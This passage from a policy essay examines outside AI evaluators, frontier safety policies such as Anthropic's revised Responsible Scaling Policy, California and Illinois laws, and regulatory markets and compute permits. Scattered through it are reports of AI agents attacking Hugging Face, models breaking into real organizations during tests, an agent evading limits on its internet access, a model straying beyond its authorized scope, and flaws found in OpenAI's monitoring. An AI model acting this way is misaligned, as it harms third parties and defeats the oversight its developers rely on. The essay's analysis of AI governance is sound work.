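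METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged that this is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depends on agreement about its scope. Goodfire will study the inner workings of OpenAI's models, mainly to help the company's own researchers.

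The main arrangements differ in how much time they allow and what the evaluators may tell the public:

| Evaluator and developer | Time | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, Hugging Face investigation | Six days | About 1,300 transcripts and nine researchers | Full report, with redactions |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, monitoring test | Three weeks | Internal code, documents and some staff | Broad summary, with redactions |
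| METR at Anthropic | Announced in October 2026 | Similar to an employee's, with a few exclusions | No veto; METR can dispute redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Four months | Selected models, training data and staff | Two reports, with redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Selected models, safety tests and staff | No results on internal-only models |

By late November, Anthropic had therefore carried out much of its September promise, at least for METR, while OpenAI had carried out only part of its own. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but argued that they did not meet Altman's pledge. The evaluators cannot read the company's internal chat, and none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Balesni recalled that in his last week at OpenAI, outside evaluators were still negotiating over small improvements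 in access. He asked colleagues why the evaluators had to negotiate for access that Altman had already promised, and said nobody had a good answer.

OpenAI describes these agreements as a first phase, and Transluce expects to return in early 2027 with broader access. OpenAI also has legitimate security concerns. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public AI models and later probed its systems, although it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. But Anthropic faces the same danger, and addresses it partly by keeping METR's embedded team apart from METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. Security therefore does not fully explain why OpenAI's terms are so much narrower.

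### Money, goodwill and reputation

METR does not accept payment from developers for its risk assessments, but according to its *Featured Research*, it does accept free access and credits from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. In August 2026 METR reported that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. The $400,000 of credits it used at OpenAI is less than 1% of that, so METR could have afforded to pay for them.

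The credits would matter more in long engagements. At the same daily rate, an investigation lasting 250 working days would use almost $17 million of credits, or nearly a quarter of what METR raised. The Hugging Face case involved an unusually large amount of data, so most work should cost less. But a smaller evaluator could easily come to depend on free computing even if it refused cash.

METR depends far more on access than on money, and it has less freedom to speak than EDF had at McDonald's. Evaluators usually have to let the developer remove confidential information from their reports, and in AI that information is often the evidence for a finding.

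In return, developers gain credibility. OpenAI said in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside testing was partly meant to "foster trust" in its own evaluations and safeguards. Some evidence suggests that it does. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), published in the month of the Hugging Face attack, ranked OpenAI first among developers for risk assessment, partly because of its "diverse engagement with external testing."

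Credit of this kind is reasonable if testing makes a developer more careful, but a company can also earn it by inviting several evaluators and giving each little time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what its evaluators examine and sets different terms for each. The magazine is not neutral, because its parent organization is suing OpenAI, but the published terms largely support this criticism.

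Evaluators respond mainly by disclosing the limits of their work. METR told Reuters that its report on Anthropic would describe its scope, access and other limitations. It had also proposed that developers allow private staff interviews and timely publication. Disclosure lets a careful reader see how much an evaluation covered. But many people will remember only that outside experts examined the company, and evaluators can do little about that.

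### Whether evaluations change releases

Developers have made changes after outside evaluations. In 2025 METR recommended changes to the safety experiments for OpenAI's gpt-oss models, and later published how the company had followed up. Anthropic revised its first pilot risk report during METR's review. OpenAI said it had fixed all vulnerabilities in its monitoring system that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

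In none of these cases did an outside evaluation delay or stop the release of a model. METR's list of its work through November 5, 2026 includes no such case either. A developer might have postponed a release after a private warning and given another reason, or none. The evaluators' clearest documented influence is therefore on safeguards, experiments and written safety arguments. These improvements are worthwhile, but they do not show that an evaluator could persuade a developer to give up a profitable release.

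### Permission and legal rights

On September 29, 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. They pledged to monitor their systems and work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator," according to NPR. OpenAI cited the accord when it announced its November agreements. But the pledge is voluntary, and an evaluator cannot use it to demand access to a company.

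Two state measures go beyond a pledge. California's AB 1405 concerns a registry of AI auditors. A registry can help the public identify auditors and hold them to common standards, but it does not by itself require developers to give them access. Illinois SB 315 provides for required audits from 2028. Developers could not decline these audits, so evaluators would have less reason to worry that a harsh report might lead a developer to stop them. If developers can still choose their auditors, though, they may favor lenient ones.

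Governments can also investigate AI companies without their consent. The Federal Trade Commission has opened an investigation into AI developers. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control," which he still has to prove in court. A court can order OpenAI to produce relevant documents, but Apollo can't compel the company to share anything.

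## Voluntary safety policies and market-based rules for AI

An outside evaluator can warn that a model is dangerous, but the developer usually decides what to do about it. Many developers have published rules for making that decision, called frontier safety policies. A policy states which safeguards the developer will apply at which level of AI capability, so that it doesn't have to decide this for the first time when a profitable model is ready for release.

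### How a frontier safety policy works

Suppose a developer worries that its models could help someone make a biological weapon. Its policy sets a capability threshold, such as the ability to give a person with ordinary scientific training significant help with the hardest steps. The developer tests each new model, perhaps by comparing how well people plan those steps with and without it. If the model reaches the threshold, the policy requires safeguards such as filters that block dangerous answers and better security against theft of the model. If those safeguards are not ready, the developer has to delay the release or, under a stricter policy, stop training more capable models.

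A developer that already planned to build the filters loses little by promising them, but the last step, a pause, can set it back months while its competitors continue.

METR developed and promoted this kind of policy in 2023. Anthropic was the first to adopt one, on September 19 of that year, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research center GovAI, explains that the first version matched capability levels with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels. Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

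In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft, promised to publish policies of this kind. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds in their policies. But each company chose its own thresholds and judged its own models, and no government could punish a company for breaking these promises. The chemical industry's Responsible Care program had the same weaknesses.

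### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic released a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that dropped the commitment to pause. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the old policy, which required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. The new version relies more on disclosure. Anthropic publishes a roadmap of planned safety work and regular risk reports, some of which outsiders review, and it separately lists what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, keeps this structure.

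Anthropic mainly argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe. If one developer stopped and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," it wrote in a blog post quoted in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026). The company had hoped that the industry would reach a consensus on the risks, but this had not happened. Anthropic also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

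The argument is reasonable but incomplete. If a careful developer pauses for a year while a careless one is only three months behind, the pause delays the dangerous technology by three months and lets the careless company build it first. A strict pledge can also distort a company's judgment by giving its testers a reason to conclude that a model is just below the threshold.

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead." But Anthropic already had well-funded competitors when it made the pledge in 2023. A pledge that holds only while competitors are slow or equally careful protects least when the race is closest, which is when a company is most tempted to cut corners.

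Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Some of them now consider developers' safety commitments worthless, and many expect Anthropic to make some safety efforts, but none that would interfere much with its business.

Anthropic's safety policy had some value because it led the company to publish risk reports that METR could criticize in detail, and it gave other companies and legislators something to copy. But its revision shows that a company can withdraw a demanding promise once keeping it looks unwise, and that the penalty is mostly bad publicity. McDonald's faced an even smaller penalty when it missed its target for reducing garbage, because hardly anyone noticed.

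### The pauses of 2026

Within six months of the revision, OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some of their work anyway. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the highest level of hacking ability in the company's safety policy. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. Later that month, it announced that it had also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks after finding that its models had broken into three real organizations during badly configured tests.

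OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent in training got around limits on its internet access. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved a model it had planned to release in October, because in internal tests it did not reliably stay within its authorized scope.

OpenAI decided on August 7 to stop work that lacked the required controls, after suspecting that a model had crossed a threshold. This is much how a safety policy is meant to work, and the policy probably influenced what OpenAI paused. But its agents had attacked Hugging Face less than a month earlier, and the attack better explains why OpenAI acted when it did. The company had just learned that it could not reliably contain its models, and it faced public anger and possible investigations. Any business might stop a process that had damaged another company, even without a written policy.

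The pauses are also limited evidence against the claim that no company can slow down alone. OpenAI and Anthropic both did so, at least for a few weeks and for part of their work. Neither seems to have lost its position as a result, although a short pause is weak evidence of how a year-long one would affect a company.

### What has become law

According to GovAI, developers' voluntary safety policies served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. The three laws turn different parts of such policies into legal requirements.

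SB 53, which California enacted in 2025, requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework for handling catastrophic risks. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The duty to follow the framework is an important addition because a developer that ignores its own published rules now breaks the law. But the developer still writes those rules and can change them. It could drop a pledge to pause, for example, as long as it published the new version and its reasons.

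California also dropped independent compliance audits from the final version of SB 53. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis of a later bill, notes that a draft of SB 53 would have made large developers hire an auditor every year and provide any materials reasonably necessary for the audit. Illinois's SB 315 is largely modeled on the California law but includes annual audits, in which the auditor must describe any material departure from the law's requirements.

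New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It resembles SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident, and it creates a state office to oversee them.

The European rules go further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, regardless of what the developers promise in their own policies. The European Commission can fine them up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order them to restrict or withdraw a model. The power to order a restriction or withdrawal is the closest equivalent in any of these laws to the commitment to pause that Anthropic gave up.

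Anthropic has since asked for stronger rules. In a June 2026 essay that the Assembly committee quotes, Dario Amodei proposed that the US government treat powerful models like airplanes. A qualified third party would test every model above a certain amount of computing power, and the government could block a model's release. The proposal is consistent with the company's reasons for revising its policy, since a law would bind competitors too. Asking for such a law also requires little of Anthropic, at least until Congress acts.

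### A market for regulators

All these laws set requirements for developers and penalties for not complying. Krupp's other idea in 1986 was to use economic incentives, and some writers on AI want to do the same.

The best-developed proposal is in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They think governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, while industry has the skill but no right to decide how much risk the public should accept. They propose that the government set the goal and license several private regulators to pursue it. Every AI company would have to buy the services of one of these regulators.

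Hadfield and Clark use biological weapons as an example. A government would announce a date by which developers must hire a licensed company to attack their models to find weaknesses. An expert group would grant a license only if an applicant's methods justified "high confidence" that a model would not help terrorists produce certain toxins. The group would not prescribe the methods, but it would keep checking how well they worked and could suspend or revoke a license.

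The acid rain program also set a goal and left the method open. Utilities in that program traded allowances to emit sulfur dioxide, whereas companies in a market for AI oversight would choose and hire a supervisor.

Developers could then favor regulators with weaker tests. Suppose regulators A and B each charge $2 million, but A's tests often find problems that delay a release by two weeks, while B's rarely do. If two weeks are worth $100 million to the developer, it would choose B even if B charged $50 million more. Hadfield and Clark want regulators to compete on cost and efficiency, not on strictness. That works only if the government notices that B's tests are worse and revokes its license.

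They acknowledge this weakness, citing the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which had no formal government oversight, and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, before which inspectors had repeatedly warned that federal oversight was inadequate. They also acknowledge that a market for regulators may not work if only two or three companies build a particular kind of AI. Frontier AI is close to this situation. If a regulator has four clients of equal size, a harsh report on one puts a quarter of its income at risk.

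*Both eyes open*, a 2023 paper that mathematically models the incentives of private regulators, assumes that the government is strong enough to make every AI company work with such a regulator. In practice, that is the hardest part to achieve. Hadfield and Clark admit that their proposal cannot make up for a lack of political will.

Results are also hard to measure. The government can judge a regulator of self-driving cars by counting accidents, but it cannot wait for catastrophes to judge a regulator meant to prevent them. Suppose the government wants the yearly chance of a disaster to stay below 1 in 1,000, but a regulator's methods leave it at 1 in 100. There is still a 95% chance that five years will pass without a disaster, in which case the regulator will seem to have done well. The expert group would therefore have to judge methods more than outcomes, which brings back some of the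 difficulty the market was supposed to avoid.

The proposal would not require the United States and China to agree on a technical standard, which they are unlikely to do soon. Each country could license only the regulators whose methods it trusted, and a developer operating across borders could hire one that several countries had licensed.

### How California's bill lost its incentive

California came close to trying a version of this idea. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 would originally have let the state's attorney general designate private organizations to certify AI models. Developers of certified models would have been protected from most lawsuits over injuries and property damage. Fathom, a non-profit that hoped to become one of the certifiers, sponsored the bill. Its *Prominent AI Scholars Back Private Governance Model in California* (2025) announced a supporting letter whose signers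 included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known AI researchers.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) sharply criticized the bill, using the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in its certified self-driving cars and puts them on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue unless it could show intentional misconduct. The committee's staff also expected certifiers to compete for clients by lowering their standards. McNerney agreed to weaken the liability protection. By May 2025, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), courts would only have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, and an injured person could have tried to prove otherwise.

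The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026 lacks even this. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to write criteria for "independent verification organizations" that assess AI risks. These organizations must manage conflicts of interest. They may charge market rates to the companies they assess, but the payment may not depend on the result. The agency must also create procedures for suspending the organizations or ending their designation.

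However, the law explicitly does not require any developer to undergo an audit, and McNerney's office calls the framework voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This provision probably changes little, since trial lawyers had pointed out in 2025 that courts could already consider whether a company had followed good safety standards.

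SB 813 therefore creates sellers for a regulatory market but does not require developers to buy from them. The legislature was right to reject the original incentive, which would have left injured people to bear the losses from a certifier's mistakes. But without an incentive or a requirement, the law has the same weakness as the shale gas certificates in Pittsburgh, because a developer that expects a bad assessment can avoid one.

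A later law could add the missing requirement. In June 2026 two members of Congress, a Republican and a Democrat, released a draft bill that would have the federal government license verification organizations and require large developers to hire one twice a year. This arrangement would be much closer to Hadfield and Clark's plan than SB 813 is.

### Permits for computing

The nearest counterpart to an emissions allowance would be a permit to use computing power. In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose such a permit, though to reduce AI's electricity use and help smaller companies compete rather than to improve safety. Their system would cover the computing that companies use to answer customers' requests but not training, because they fear that limiting training would harm research.

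Each company would receive free allowances, and one that used less energy per computation than a benchmark would have some left to sell. Bornstein and Bedi also offer a short mathematical argument that companies would compute less. In their model, more computing improves a company's results, but by less and less. The company stops when the gain from one more unit no longer covers its cost. If each unit costs *a* and an allowance for it costs *b*, the company uses

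(*k* / (*a* + *b*))^(1/(*k* + 1))

units, where *k* describes how quickly the gains shrink. With *k* = 1 and *a* = 0.01, a company that needs no allowances uses 10 units. If an allowance costs 0.03, it uses 5. Free allowances have the same effect, as they did for power plants.

The mathematics is correct, but the formula assumes that allowances have a price and leaves out how many there are. In a real market, the price depends on scarcity, and sulfur dioxide allowances sold for pennies once they were no longer scarce.

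Bornstein and Bedi's allowances might not be scarce. The government would set each company's allocation by multiplying the amount of computing the company does by the benchmark for energy use. A company that doubled its computing would eventually receive about twice as many allowances, so total energy use could keep growing. The White House's first draft of the acid rain program, which EDF refused to support, had the same flaw.

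A permit system meant to prevent catastrophes would also have to cover training, where models acquire dangerous abilities, and developers' internal use of their models, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal tests. It would need a reliable way to measure computation. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes chips that count their own computations and shut down at a set limit. The chips would produce receipts for auditors to check, and inspectors might visit the largest computing centers. They would serve the same purpose as the emissions monitors in a power plant's smokestack, but everyone involved would have to trust that nobody had tampered with the chips.

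### Why sulfur dioxide is easier to count

Even a perfect meter would measure computation, not the risk that the public cares about. Newsom raised this problem in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier safety bill that applied only to very large and expensive models. He asked whether the law should consider a model's cost and amount of computation or its actual risks.

Cutting a ton of sulfur dioxide nearly always helps someone, whichever plant emits it, although the amount of harm avoided depends on where it would have landed. The same amount of computing might train a model to design toxins, translate recipes or detect cyberattacks, so cutting it would not reliably reduce harm. It might also run the safety tests that evaluators want more of, which a permit system would make more expensive. A power plant could save allowances by installing a scrubber, but a developer would save none by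 spending heavily on safeguards, because safeguards don't reduce the number of computations.

Trading could also make the danger worse. Suppose the law caps training at 100 units a year and gives ten developers 10 units each. If one developer buys all the allowances of four others, it can train a model with 50 units, which would be far more capable than any of the ten could have built before, even though the total stays within the cap. A similar trade in sulfur dioxide allowances moves pollution from one place to another, whereas this one could create an ability that no model had before. A limit on each model would prevent this, but it would also rule out many of the trades the market was meant to allow.

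The cap would also weaken as developers learned to do more with the same computing power. If the computing needed for a given ability fell by half every year, after three years a cap of 100 units would allow what had taken 800 units at the start. The cap itself would encourage these efficiency gains. Bornstein and Bedi credit American limits on chip exports with pushing the Chinese developer DeepSeek to find efficient methods, which let it match leading models at a fraction of the cost. Greater efficiency is welcome if the goal is to save electricity, but it defeats a cap meant to limit what AI can do. The government would have to keep lowering the cap, a power Congress did not give EPA over sulfur dioxide.

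Bornstein and Bedi also briefly mention putting a price on harm instead of computing. A developer would pay a deposit and get it back with interest if its model caused no safety problems for a set period. This would reward safeguards directly and avoid the need to measure computing use. It might work for frequent, moderate harms such as break-ins at other companies. For a catastrophe, the deposit would have to be enormous to influence developers, and the government would learn that it had been too small only after the damage was done.
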